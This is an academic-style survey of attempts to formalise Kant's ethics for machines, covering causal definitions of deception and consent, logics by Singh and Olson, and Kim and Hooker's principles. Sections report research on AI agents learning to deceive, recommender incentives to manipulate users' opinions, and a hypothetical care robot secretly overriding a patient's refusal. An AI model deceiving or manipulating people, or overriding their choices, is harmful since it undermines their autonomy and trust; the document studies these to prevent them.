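Compagno and Zennaro prove that this works in simple cases where two effects branch off from one action. They assume that the agent knows the true causal structure. For systems that people understand less well, they say a model would have to account for what the agent knows, and they refer to Friedenberg and Halpern's *Intents in Actions* (2025). The agent's knowledge matters for judging whether someone uses a person. Kleingeld's careful researcher, for example, is fooled by an identical twin and so acts on a false belief about who has agreed to what.

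### Deception and the false promise

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

Ward and other colleagues supplied one in 2023, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and use. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if three conditions hold:

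1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

Under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The definition doesn't require S to say anything untrue, so it also covers misleading people with carefully chosen truths.

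Kant's false promise fits this definition well. Suppose nine in ten people who ask a lender for money can repay it. The lender gains 20 from a loan that is repaid, loses 100 on one that is not, and gets 0 by refusing. If everybody promises to repay, lending earns an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the lender lends to anyone who promises. He refuses anyone who admits they cannot repay. The borrower in Kant's example cannot repay, values the money at 100, and dislikes lying enough to subtract 5 for it.

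| What the borrower does | What the lender does | Borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises falsely | Lends | 95 | −100 |
| Admits he cannot repay | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Admits he cannot repay, with the loan guaranteed | Lends anyway | 100 | −100 |

The borrower prefers the false promise to an honest admission, by 95 to 0. If he were certain to get the loan either way, he would prefer honesty, by 100 to 95. He therefore intends to cause the lender's decision, which is the first condition. The lender acts as he would with proof that the borrower could repay, and would have refused with proof that the borrower could not. The lender therefore believes, wrongly, that the borrower can repay. The borrower does not believe this, so all three conditions hold. They would also hold if the borrower had no idea whether he could repay and promised anyway.

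The definition mentions only an intention to cause the lender's *decision*. To find out whether the borrower also intends the false belief, the modeller has to give the belief its own variable:

```
believes := promises
lends := believes
```

If `believes` is held at true, as the promise would make it, and the borrower tells the truth, the lender still lends and the borrower gets 100 instead of 95. The borrower therefore intends the lender's false belief as a means of getting the loan. This supports the usual explanation of Kant's example, that the borrower uses the lender's power of belief. The borrower foresees the lender's loss but doesn't intend it. If the lender were going to lose 100 in some other way, say to a burglar, an honest borrower would still get nothing, so this borrower would still lie.

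The belief variable is worth adding because the three conditions can also count an innocent remark as deception. Suppose a host says "It's getting late" to make her guest go home. He wrongly concludes that the host is ill and leaves for that reason, though he would have stayed if he had known she was well. The three conditions are met, since the host intended him to leave, his false belief affected his decision, and she does not share that belief. But she has not deceived him, because she never intended him to think she was ill.

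Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train programs that do not deceive. In their first game, a weak player can pretend to be strong to avoid being attacked. One training method cut the link between this player's signal and the opponent's decision, so that the player could not learn to exploit it. The other, called shielding, checked each new policy for deception in every possible situation and rejected any that failed. Both methods produced honest players. In a second game, a player could gain only by influencing the other. The first method left that player unable to learn anything, while shielding found the best honest policy. A program that cannot learn to influence people also cannot learn to teach or advise them. Shielding avoids this problem, but checking every situation is feasible only in very small games.

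The definition identifies deception but does not settle whether it is wrong. The husband who lies to his sister-in-law about a surprise party deceives her, and a poker player who bluffs deceives his opponents.

### Incentives to influence people

Some programs may use people without deceiving them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists if an agent can gain by using its decision to control some variable. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes such a variable as one the agent is "interested in and able to control".

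Their main example is a program that recommends posts and receives a reward for each click. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. Suppose that a neutral feed gets five clicks a day and a feed of angry posts, which makes her angrier, gets seven. To test for an incentive, we imagine that she sees the angry posts but has the opinions she would have had after a neutral feed. If she now clicks only three times, the change in her opinions accounts for four of the seven clicks, so the program has an incentive to control her opinions.

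An engineer can often rule out such an incentive from a diagram of the system, without knowing any of the numbers. The incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the program's decision to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to the program's reward. Everitt and colleagues remove the second link by rewarding the program for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. The program then has no incentive to change her opinions, but it still has an incentive to show her posts she will like, and these may change her opinions as a side effect.

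An incentive to control a variable depends on what the best policy would gain from controlling it, while an intention depends on why the agent chose the policy it actually follows. Intentions alone will not identify manipulation. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender with two equally good policies, one that matches the user's taste and one that shows her addictive videos, and the program intends her to watch under both.

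Profiting from a change in someone's preferences also does not amount to using them merely as a means. A stop-smoking app that is paid only when its subscribers quit has an incentive to change what they want, but they signed up for that change. A program can also use people merely as means without changing them. A recommender might secretly sell a user's private messages to an insurer without influencing her opinions. She has not agreed to this and could not prevent it, so it fails most of the consent-based tests, even if the sale never affects her.

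### Why consent resists a causal definition

Part of consent is easy to represent in a causal model. For example, O'Neill requires that refusing would stop the action. A program can check this by setting the variable for refusal to true and seeing whether the action still happens. The robot that hides Ruth's medicine fails this check.

A person's yes counts as consent only if they have enough information, are competent to decide and agree voluntarily. A causal model can partly represent each of these conditions, but each also depends on what people owe one another.

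To define informed consent, a modeller needs a list of the facts that patients are entitled to know, and no set of causal equations will provide it. A modeller might say instead that a patient was not properly informed if she would have refused had she known some further fact. This test is too strict, because she might have refused if she had known how her surgeon votes, and surgeons don't have to tell patients that. It is also too lenient, because a surgeon who never mentions that an operation will leave a woman infertile has not obtained her informed consent, even if she would have agreed anyway.

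Recording consent as a single yes also leaves out its limits. Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive programs, and the second covers extended deception in "bounded or consented environments" such as games. They warn that a deceptive character who wins a player's trust may also draw out personal information. A player who agreed to let the character lie about where treasure is hidden probably did not agree to let it trick her into giving her home address, even though the program may use the same technique for both.

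Competence seems to be more of a causal matter, since competent people can respond to reasons. A tester could vary the risks of a treatment and see whether the patient's answer changes, but this test can misjudge both children and adults. A five-year-old will change his answer if he hears that the injection hurts, yet he cannot consent to surgery. An adult who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds may give the same answer whatever the risks, and most doctors would still regard her as competent. Someone also has to decide how much understanding a decision requires, which depends partly on what is at stake.

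Voluntariness is even harder to formalize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a man who acts with a gun to his head. He does not intend his action if it is the only one possible in the model, but he does if the model also includes the option of refusing and dying. Neither answer settles whether he consents, since a man who deliberately hands over his wallet at gunpoint has still been robbed.

A modeller could try to define coercion by its effect on the person's options, since a threat makes refusing worse and an offer makes agreeing better. Both comparisons need a baseline. Suppose a man in a boat agrees to rescue a drowning swimmer for £10,000. The swimmer is better off than if the boat had stayed in the harbour, but worse off than if the man had rescued him for free, which many people would say he owes the swimmer. A modeller can use a causal model to calculate both differences, but not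 to determine which baseline to use.

These difficulties also affect the idea that a person *could* consent. Suppose that a program trained on Ruth's past choices predicts, with 98% confidence, that she would take the medicine if the robot asked her. Even if the prediction is right, the robot has not asked her, and the prediction does not give her the real chance to refuse that O'Neill requires. It also does not show that she would have the sufficient reasons to agree that Parfit requires, since fraudsters can also predict who will say yes. A recommender that can change its user's preferences could also make its own predictions of consent come true.

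Korsgaard's version of possible consent seems easier to program. A modeller can set "the lender knows the plan" to true, simulate his response, and check whether the plan still works. But if a generous lender hands over the money anyway, the plan still works in the model, whereas Korsgaard might count the payment as a gift. The modeller can add a variable that separates gifts from loans, but must first decide what makes a payment one or the other.

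## Formalising universal law and compatible plans instead

Kant's formula of universal law requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. This looks like a consistency test that a computer could run, and it doesn't mention consent or the use of a person. If Kant was right that his formulas all express one law, a programmer could formalise this one without having to define "merely as a means".

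### One law or two

Kant writes that there is "only a single categorical imperative" and then restates it at least five times. *On the Singularity of the Categorical Imperative* argues that every version expresses the same principle, but grants that several appear to add new requirements and that Kant spends little time showing they are equivalent.

A programmer who only wants the right verdicts needs only the weaker claim that the formulas forbid and require the same things. *How Are the Different Formulas of the Categorical Imperative Related?* (2015) accepts this claim, but adds that the two formulas give different moral guidance on the prevailing reading of universal law, which is a reason to look for another reading. *On the Universal Law and Humanity Formulas* (2012), a University of Michigan dissertation, also makes the formulas agree by reinterpreting both. A program built on the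 usual reading of universal law therefore cannot rely on an equivalence defended for a different reading.

One famous case suggests that the usual readings of the universal law and humanity formulas can lead to different conclusions. A murderer who is hiding his purpose asks you where his intended victim is. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard argued that universal law permits you to lie to him. The lie would still work if everybody told it, because he supposes that you don't know who he is. But he cannot assent to being deceived, so the lie fails her test for the humanity formula, and she concluded that the humanity formula is stricter.

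### From Kroy to Isabelle

Moshe Kroy's partial formalisation of 1976 covered both formulas. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) describes its central idea as the principle that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This stops people from making exceptions for themselves, but a code that allows everybody to lie also satisfies it. Kroy's logic also evaluates acts and cannot represent maxims. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, regards the result as a version of the Golden Rule, which Kant dismissed.

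Thirty years later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways in which a machine might apply the categorical imperative. It could deduce actions directly from facts and check them for consistency. It could use non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as when we decide that a promise is binding and then learn that someone extracted it at gunpoint. Or it could treat moral deliberation like revising a set of beliefs, where accepting a new belief may mean giving up an old one.

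*Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a bare consistency test may forbid only maxims that plainly contradict themselves. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had already made a similar complaint, calling the formula of universal law an "empty formalism". A world in which nobody lends money is not contradictory, so a critic can ask why a false promise should fail the test.

Kant fills the gap with further principles. In the suicide example, he assumes that the purpose of self-love is to further life. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, follows Powers in arguing that such principles hold only in general. Even Kant might allow a man to sacrifice his life to save people he loves. A single exception makes a strict logical rule false, so Powers thought a Kantian machine would need non-monotonic reasoning.

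Singh and Olson answer the charge of emptiness with Korsgaard's "practical contradiction" reading. On this reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on that maxim. The agent supplies the purpose, so the test does not depend on what self-love is for. The test also covers violence, which remains possible even if everyone engages in it. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. If all mothers did this, her own mother might have killed her in infancy, which would defeat her purpose.

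Singh wrote this reading into Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can find some of them automatically. The underlying logic can state that an act is obligatory in a given context. With *C* for a maxim's circumstances, *A* for its act and *G* for its goal, Singh's definitions amount to the following:

```
s wills M:                 in every possible world, if C holds then s does A
M is effective for s:      G comes about if and only if s wills M
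M is not universalisable:  if everyone wills M, then M is not effective for s
Axiom:                     a well-formed maxim that is not universalisable is prohibited
```

Singh ran eight tests on this system, on Kroy's and on the base logic alone. The base logic passed none. Kroy's system passed two, because it adds something to the base logic and applies obligations to everybody. Singh's passed all eight, including tests of whether obligations can conflict and whether the system can prohibit both lying, which depends on a convention, and killing, which does not. Singh also used Isabelle to prove that lying is prohibited but joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who do not believe it, and that one may lie to the murderer at the door.

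These results are weaker than they look because of how "well formed" is defined. Singh found that the axiom leads to a contradiction unless it excludes maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already include the act and the goal. But the published definition excludes far more. It requires "if *C* then *G*" and "if *C* then *s* does *A*" to be false in every possible world. In this logic, an if-then statement is false only where its first part is true and its second part is false. A maxim is therefore well formed only if its circumstances always hold, its goal never comes about and *s* never performs the act. So *s* never wills the maxim, which makes "everyone wills it" always false and any statement beginning "if everyone wills it" trivially true. Every well-formed maxim then counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits all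 of them.

The published proof that lying is wrong bears this out, because it never uses the definition of a lie or the assumption that people stop believing a statement once everybody lies about it. The axiom would also prohibit jokes, so Isabelle can prove jokes permissible only from assumptions that contradict one another. The error may be easy to fix by requiring only that the circumstances *can* hold without the act or the goal. Until somebody reruns the proofs with that change, the system's success in prohibiting lies and killings is poor evidence that it captures Kant's test.

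### Olson's logic

Olson builds a logic around purposes and causes. `Does(a, b)` means that agent *a* does *b*, and `Wills(a, φ)` means that *a* is committed to making φ true. `For(φ, ψ)` is the maxim "I will do φ to achieve ψ". Six rules connect these terms:

- **R1.** If an act causes a result, then whenever the act is done the result holds.
- **R2.** Nobody wills both φ and not-φ.
- **R3.** If φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ also wills ψ.
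- **R4.** Willing has preconditions, such as being alive.
- **R5.** Anyone who acts on a maxim does the act and wills its purpose.
- **R6.** If someone acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.

In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a promise she does not intend to keep. The logic universalises her maxim by replacing the names with variables. "Karli" becomes everyone who shares her purpose, and "Jan" becomes "some agent", because a universal law would not plausibly have everyone deceive Jan in particular.

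```
M      =  For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

UL(M)  =  ∀a₁ ( Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)) )
```

The universal law `UL(M)` states that all agents who want travel money make a false promise to somebody. A maxim is permissible if and only if Karli can will both the maxim and its universal law without contradiction, given a stock of background facts. The proof that hers is impermissible uses three such facts:

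- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1 somebody else wants travel money, so the law implies that somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this too.
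2. By B3, nobody then believes any promise to repay, and Karli wills that as well.
3. By B2, no promise to repay gets anyone travel money. Karli therefore wills that her own promise does *not* get her the money, and by R2 she does not will that it does.
4. Karli also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her promise *does* get her the money.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

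The proof follows Kant's argument closely. It derives its moral conclusion from the rules and what look like three ordinary facts about lending, without assuming that lying is wrong.

### A premise that is too strong

Under the formal version of B3, a single false promise by anyone to anyone destroys all belief in promises to repay. B3 is false, because people go on lending even though many borrowers default.

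It also makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's maxim implies that she makes a false promise, and by B3 that one promise is enough to stop Jan from believing her. The contradiction therefore follows without B1 and without assuming that anyone else makes false promises. The proof shows only that no lie could work given B3, although it was meant to show what happens when everybody lies.

The logic can also forbid an honest borrower to ask for a loan. Suppose the background facts include one false promise, made last year in another town. B3 and B2 then imply that no promise to repay gets anyone travel money. R3 commits the honest borrower to willing whatever the background facts imply, so she wills both that her promise will work and that it will not.

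R3 causes trouble even without B3. The proof needs R3 to apply to background facts, and in this logic a true statement follows from anything, so an agent who wills anything wills every fact. If one of the facts is that Karli has no travel money yet, she wills both having it and not having it, and even a maxim of earning it becomes impermissible. Adding times to the logic would solve this, because Karli can lack the money in May and have it in July without contradiction.

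Olson acknowledges, citing Powers, that practices such as promising survive occasional failures, and plans to add quantifiers like "few" and "most". B3 could then require only that most promises be true. Universalising the maxim would then have some effect on the verdict, but the verdict would depend on how many people act on it. The lender in the earlier example, who gains 20 from a repaid loan and loses 100 from a default, profits as long as more than five in six borrowers repay. If 1,000 people borrow from him and the 50 who want to travel all promise falsely, he still gains an average of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14 per loan, so he keeps lending and Karli's maxim passes. If her purpose is simply to get money, all 1,000 borrowers share it, so lending stops and the maxim fails.

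### Who supplies the maxim

The verdict therefore depends on whether Karli's purpose is "travel money" or "money". Olson's logic does not determine which, because it takes the maxim as an input, as Singh's system does. Olson calls this a real limitation and notes that a murder might pass the test under the description "destroys a collection of cells". Choosing the relevant description seems to require the moral judgement that the formula was meant to replace.

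People can exploit this by tailoring their maxims. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". Too few people are named John Doe for their lies to ruin anyone's trust, so the maxim passes. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims partly to prevent such tricks, but Karli's case shows that a purpose can be tailored just as easily.

Hooker and Kim (2018) offer the best answer in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They argue that a plan must be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who turns on his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few drivers are in exactly that position, so a plan limited to it could be universalised. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children from day care, his real plan is to use it whenever punctuality matters and he can get away with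 it. If every ambulance driver did that, the city would crack down and nobody would get away with it.

This handles the John Doe case, since he would presumably still lie if he changed his name. But it makes the test depend on what agents would do in other situations, which Hooker and Kim leave to humans to find out. The test also has trouble with agents whose reasons really are narrow. Suppose Karli would lie to fund a trip but never to pay her rent. Her narrow maxim then accurately describes her reasoning, so her lie may pass, even though Jan loses the same amount of money whether the maxim is narrow or broad.

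### Helping people for the sake of leisure

Olson also considers the maxim of helping nobody, so as to have time for leisure. Kant objects that nobody could *will* a world in which everyone lived this way. Olson reconstructs this objection by assuming that everyone wants leisure and that no rational agent stays alive without someone else's help. If everybody who wants leisure helps no one, then no one helps Karli, and she is not alive. By R4 she must be alive to will anything, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not.

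Kantians call this a contradiction in the will. The false promise involves a contradiction in conception, because its conflict concerns the purpose stated in the maxim. Kant links contradictions in conception to perfect duties and contradictions in the will to imperfect ones. Unlike Kroy's and Singh's logics, Olson's can distinguish the two kinds of contradiction.

The trouble starts when Olson derives a positive duty, using this definition:

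```
Obl(For(φ, ψ))  :=  Imp(For(¬φ, ψ))
```

In words, doing φ for the purpose ψ is obligatory if omitting φ for that purpose is impermissible. Since Karli is not permitted to help nobody for the sake of leisure, she must help somebody *for the sake of leisure*. Olson reads this simply as a duty to help someone, but the formula still includes the purpose. By R6, acting on this duty would even require her help to cause the leisure.

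A person who follows Olson's formula uses others to get free time instead of making their ends her own. Karli's goal does nothing for the person she helps, so Lindner and Bentzen's formalisation of Kant would forbid the maxim that Olson's makes obligatory, for the same reason it forbade Bob's flowers.

A better definition would fix part of this. The ban on refusing all help for the sake of leisure implies only that Karli may not live by that policy, so she remains free to help her neighbours for their own sake. But it still would not make their good one of her ends. Olson writes that a contradiction in the will requires an agent to adopt whatever end the universal law would have defeated, and here that end is Karli's own survival.

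### Compatible plans

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, combine a principle derived from universal law with one derived from humanity, while acknowledging that their versions differ from Kant's. They evaluate action plans, written `C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)`, which means that agent *a* takes the reasons *C* to justify the action *A*. Their generalisation principle is:

```
◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x))  ∧  C(a)  ∧  A(a) )
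```

Here `◇ₐ` means "*a* can rationally believe that" and `P` means "it is physically possible that". The agent must be able to believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, the shop would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test.

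The autonomy principle compares the plans of different people. Agent *a*'s plan is compatible with *b*'s plan, `C′(b) ⇒ᵦ A′(b)`, if:

```
◇ₐ P( A(a) ∧ A′(b) )   ∨   ¬□ₐ P( C(a) ∧ C′(b) )
```

The symbol `□ₐ` means "rationality requires *a* to believe that". So either *a* can believe that both actions could happen, or *a* can believe that the reasons for them could never apply together. An agent may not adopt a plan that is incompatible with another person's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. Kim and colleagues argue that anyone who overrides another person's plan for certain reasons endorses being treated the same way whenever those reasons apply, and so decides not to do what he decides to do.

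Because of the clause about reasons, the principle permits some coercion. For example, a man is about to cross the road to catch a bus, and a stranger pulls him back from a car he hasn't noticed. The two actions are incompatible. But his plan was to cross if no cars were coming, and the stranger's was to stop him because one was coming. Those reasons cannot both apply, so the stranger has not violated his autonomy.

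Each principle, when applied to a case, yields what Kim and colleagues call a test proposition, which the machine judges true or false using learned facts. Surveys of shop owners could provide evidence about how they would respond to mass theft. Data on drivers could suggest whether they would ignore ambulances that used their sirens on every trip. Kim and colleagues insist that the principles themselves not be derived from such facts, because a system that learns its ethics from human behaviour also learns human prejudice, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when Twitter users fed it racist remarks.

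This division keeps a machine from treating whatever people do as right, and it lets critics check the facts separately from the principles. McDonald objected in 2022 that imagining a world in which everybody steals goes far beyond the pattern recognition neural networks are good at, but current language models can easily describe such a world. A more lasting problem is that some of the "facts" are partly moral, such as whether a patient's consent was informed.

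The autonomy principle does better than Lindner and Bentzen's rule in the case of Ruth, whose robot hides medicine in her porridge. Ruth plans not to take the medicine because of its side effects, and the robot plans to give it to her because she is ill. Both sets of reasons apply, but the two plans cannot both succeed, so the robot appears to violate her autonomy. This result depends on Ruth having a *plan*, as Hooker and Kim's analysis of a similar case shows. They consider a machine that tells a supervisor when a patient refuses medication. The patient may prefer to keep this quiet, but a preference is not a plan, so the report by itself does not violate anyone's autonomy. It would violate the patient's autonomy if it made her lose privileges that she planned to use, unless she had agreed to that risk beforehand.

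However, the principle leaves a large gap in Ruth's protection because it covers only ethical plans. Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it violates their utility principle, which requires an action that the agent can rationally believe does at least as much good for everyone affected as any permitted alternative. If the evidence for the medicine is so strong that Ruth cannot rationally believe this about refusing it, her refusal is unethical, and the robot may override it without violating her autonomy. The generalisation principle might still prohibit the trick with the porridge, since patients would start checking their food if every robot did this. It offers less protection against a robot that holds her down, because force can work even when she knows what the robot is doing.

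The autonomy test also permits serious risks to others. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who must brake hard to avoid a pedestrian while another car follows closely. They argue that braking does not violate the following driver's autonomy, because the first driver can rationally believe that a collision *might* not happen, "even if this is improbable". By the same reasoning, firing a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at somebody is compatible with all of that person's plans. The utility principle would usually forbid this, but would allow it for a large enough benefit.

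### The brie, the locked car and the swerving car

McDonald gives three counterexamples to the framework. In one, two guests at a party each want the last slice of brie, and whoever reaches the table first takes it. Their plans conflict, but neither guest has done anything wrong, so the autonomy principle seems too strict.

Kim and colleagues could reply that wanting the brie is only a preference, and that a sensible guest plans to take the slice *if she gets there first*. Both guests cannot get there first, so their reasons never apply at the same time and the plans are compatible. This works if both guests plan this way. But if each plans to take the slice regardless, each plan is ethical only if the other is not, and the principle cannot determine which one is. The reply succeeds by adding the rule "first come, first served" to the plans, which comes from etiquette rather than the logic.

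In "Lock", a buyer accepts terms under which his self-driving car stays locked unless he is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. McDonald argues that everyone could agree to these terms and that they maximise utility, so all three principles permit them, even though the driver ends up trapped in his car. Hooker and Kim require consent to be informed and free, with realistic alternatives, so the buyer's consent would not count if every car on the market came with the same terms. If he did have a choice, their account makes things worse for him, because they hold that a person who has consented to interference can rationally make only plans that allow for it. If he then changes his mind and wants to get out, he has no rational plan that the lock violates. O'Neill's requirement that people be able to stop what is happening by refusing would protect him, because it applies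 to his refusal now.

In "Veer", everyone in a society owns a self-driving car and agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may save its occupants by swerving into a pedestrian, or into a group smaller than the number of people on board. McDonald thinks this policy passes the three principles but treats the pedestrians it kills merely as means. Kim and colleagues could answer that some pedestrians are children, who have not agreed to the policy. They could also deny that the policy always maximises utility, since killing one pedestrian to save one occupant does not reduce the number of deaths.

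McDonald's diagnosis is also doubtful. On Kerstein's definition, the car does not use the pedestrian, just as the state would not use the passengers of a hijacked plane by shooting it down. The ban on mere use therefore does not explain what is wrong with the policy. The requirement to treat her as an end may explain it, but McDonald does not say how a machine would apply that requirement, and doubts that current systems could even recognise persons in the moral sense.

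McDonald's argument is stronger on the duty to help. The generalisation principle tests only whether a universal practice is *possible*, and a world of people who ignore one another is possible. The principle therefore lacks the contradiction in the will that Olson's logic provides. The utility principle would require help, but as part of maximising total utility, which removes the latitude that Kant's duty allows.

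### Whether either route reaches the humanity formula

On the practical contradiction reading, universal law condemns many of the same acts as the humanity formula, but for odd reasons. Olson applies the logic to Karli's plan to murder Jan, a rival candidate, to get and keep a job. The maxim fails because, if everybody did this, someone who wanted the job would murder Karli. The proof needs no premise about what Jan loses. Similarly, the mother's maxim fails because of the danger to the mother herself. A Kantian can reply that universalising a maxim puts the agent in the victim's position, and so respects the victim indirectly. That may be what Kant had in mind, but the formal test checks only whether the agent's plan would still work.

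Some plans would still work if everyone adopted them. Suppose a bystander's maxim is to push a heavy man off a footbridge whenever this will stop a trolley from killing five people. Runaway trolleys are so rare that nobody would start avoiding footbridges, and pushing would stop them just as well if everyone did it. The maxim therefore passes the universal law test, although on most accounts it treats the man merely as a means. On this reading, the two formulas can give different verdicts, so formalising universal law does not formalise the humanity formula.

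The autonomy principle comes closer because it treats other people as agents with their own plans. It forbids pushing the heavy man, since the push is incompatible with his plans. But Kim and colleagues also hold that a driver who fails to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy, so omissions count. The principle therefore also forbids *not* pushing the man, which is incompatible with the plans of the five people on the track. In the standard trolley case, it likewise forbids both pulling the lever and leaving it alone. It cannot distinguish using a person from harming one as a side effect, or killing from letting die.

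Hooker and Kim's earlier version offers a partial answer. It uses a one-way relation of interference, in which pulling a man off the street interferes with his crossing, but not the reverse. With this relation, they could say that the trolley, not the bystander, interferes with the five people's plans. But they leave interference undefined, assuming it is clear enough for practical purposes.

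## Recognising persons, applying rules and computing verdicts

Hooker and Kim can leave interference undefined only because they expect whoever uses their principle to recognise it. Every universal moral principle relies on its users in this way. To apply the ban on using persons merely as means, someone has to recognise the persons in a situation, notice what is happening to them and work out what the ban implies. Several philosophers doubt that a program could recognise these things, and computer scientists have proved that no program can do all of the calculating.

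### Telling persons from things

McDonald directs an argument about recognition at Kim and colleagues' design, in which neural networks supply the facts and logical principles supply the morality. It has three premises:

1. To apply the humanity formula, a machine must tell persons from things, and using a person from using a person merely as a means.
2. Drawing these distinctions takes moral insight, because the descriptive facts do not make them obvious.
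3. Neural networks supply only descriptive facts.

McDonald concludes that such a machine could not apply the formula. To support premise 2, he imagines software that never mistakes a human being for anything else. It would still lack the concept of a person, because people who agree about who is human can disagree about who is a person. For Kant, a person must be able to govern themselves by moral rules. Harry Frankfurt requires desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. R. Jay Wallace, who criticises Frankfurt, requires the ability to respond to reasons. Peter Singer would count some animals, but not all human beings, as persons.

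The choice of test changes the program's output. The last row of this table is close to Singer's view.

| The program tests for | Newborn | Adult with severe dementia | Chimpanzee | Rational extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human biology | Person | Person | Thing | Thing |
| rational choice now | Thing | Probably a thing | Thing, on Kant's view | Person |
| rational choice at some time in life | Person, if she grows up | Person | Thing, on Kant's view | Person |
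| awareness of having a past and a future | Thing | Probably a thing | Probably a person | Person |

A newborn cannot yet set herself ends or choose means to them. Kant divides the world into persons and things, with no third category, so a program that tested for a present capacity for rational choice would classify her as a thing. Few Kantians accept that. Some count a being as a person if it has the capacity at any time in its life. This includes most newborns and a retired teacher with severe dementia, but excludes a child whose brain damage will prevent her from ever reasoning. Others count that child as a person because she belongs to a kind of being that normally reasons, but this makes the test close to one of human biology.

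Dementia also suggests that a yes-or-no answer is too crude. A man who can no longer follow a conversation may still push away a spoon or prefer one nurse to another. He cannot consent to a medical study, but he still has some ends that a carer can respect.

A designer could tell a care robot to treat every human being as a person, which is a sensible precaution because treating a person as a thing is a much worse mistake than treating a thing as a person. But if the robot also had to get each person's consent, it could not change a baby's nappy, because a baby cannot consent. The designer therefore has to specify separately whose decisions the robot must accept. That group would exclude newborns, although their good still limits what the robot may do.

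With animals, the verdict can depend on a single entry in HERA's list of moral patients. Suppose a cook kills a pig to make bacon. If the modeller lists the pig, Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids the killing, because the death harms a moral patient and brings about a goal that doesn't benefit it. If the modeller leaves the pig off, the rule permits the killing. Kant would leave it off, since he thought that people have no duties to animals, only a duty to themselves not to become cruel. A program that left animals off the list would therefore represent his principle correctly, and anyone who objected to its verdicts on animals would be disagreeing with Kant.

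These cases partly support premise 2. Choosing the test is a moral decision, which a photograph of a newborn cannot settle. Looking for the chosen feature is much more like ordinary fact-finding, since psychologists can check whether a patient understands her options and can compare them. Designers could therefore supply the moral insight in advance and have the machine look for the features they picked. The distinction between using people and using them merely as means is similar. On Fahmy's account, drawing it requires knowing what people owe one another, which supports McDonald, but on an actual-consent account it depends mostly on facts about what somebody agreed to.

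Premise 3 is weaker. Human eyes and ears also take in only light and sound, yet people recognise persons. McDonald doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the moral from the descriptive in a concept such as "person". If he is right, a network that learns from how people use the word will also learn some of its moral content. He was writing in 2022, shortly before chatbots that can debate personhood at length came into general use. His claim that a moral machine would also require "a great advance in moral philosophy by humans" is better supported. People who prefer different rows of the table would label the training examples differently, and an engineer could not determine who was right by collecting more data.

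### Rules for applying rules

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that applying a rule requires judgement, a talent that people can practise on examples but cannot learn from instructions. Someone who has a general rule must still decide whether a case falls under it. Another rule might help, but then she must decide whether the case falls under that rule, and so on without end unless she uses judgement. A doctor may therefore know everything in the textbook and still misjudge a patient. The same regress arises for a robot that may not coerce anyone. If its designer adds that a threat is coercive when it leaves no reasonable alternative, the robot then needs a rule for "reasonable".

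The regress proves that some step in applying a rule has to happen without a further rule, but not that a human being has to take that step. A computer's processor adds two numbers without following further instructions on how to add, because its circuits carry out the addition. The regress has no bearing on whether a machine can take the unguided step well when the question is about coercion.

Onora O'Neill draws the more modest lesson that principles are not algorithms. They rule out some actions and leave a great deal open, so critics who find Kant's ethics rigid have mistaken principles for complete instructions. She also points out that a judge classifies an existing act, whereas someone deciding what to do must find an action that meets several requirements at once, as when a nurse looks for a way of giving bad news that is honest without being brutal. A program that labels finished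 descriptions does the judge's job, but a care robot would also need to do the nurse's, by producing possible actions before checking them.

The Kant scholar Barbara Herman argues that before people can test a maxim, they need "rules of moral salience", which they acquire as children. These rules help people notice which features of a situation call for moral attention, but do not tell them what to do. Someone who steps on a stranger's foot, for example, notices the pain and ignores the colour of the shoe. Herman suggests that such rules spell out what it is to respect persons as ends in themselves. If she is right, a programmer cannot avoid the humanity formula by formalising universal law, since people need some version of the humanity formula to write the maxims that the universal law test examines.

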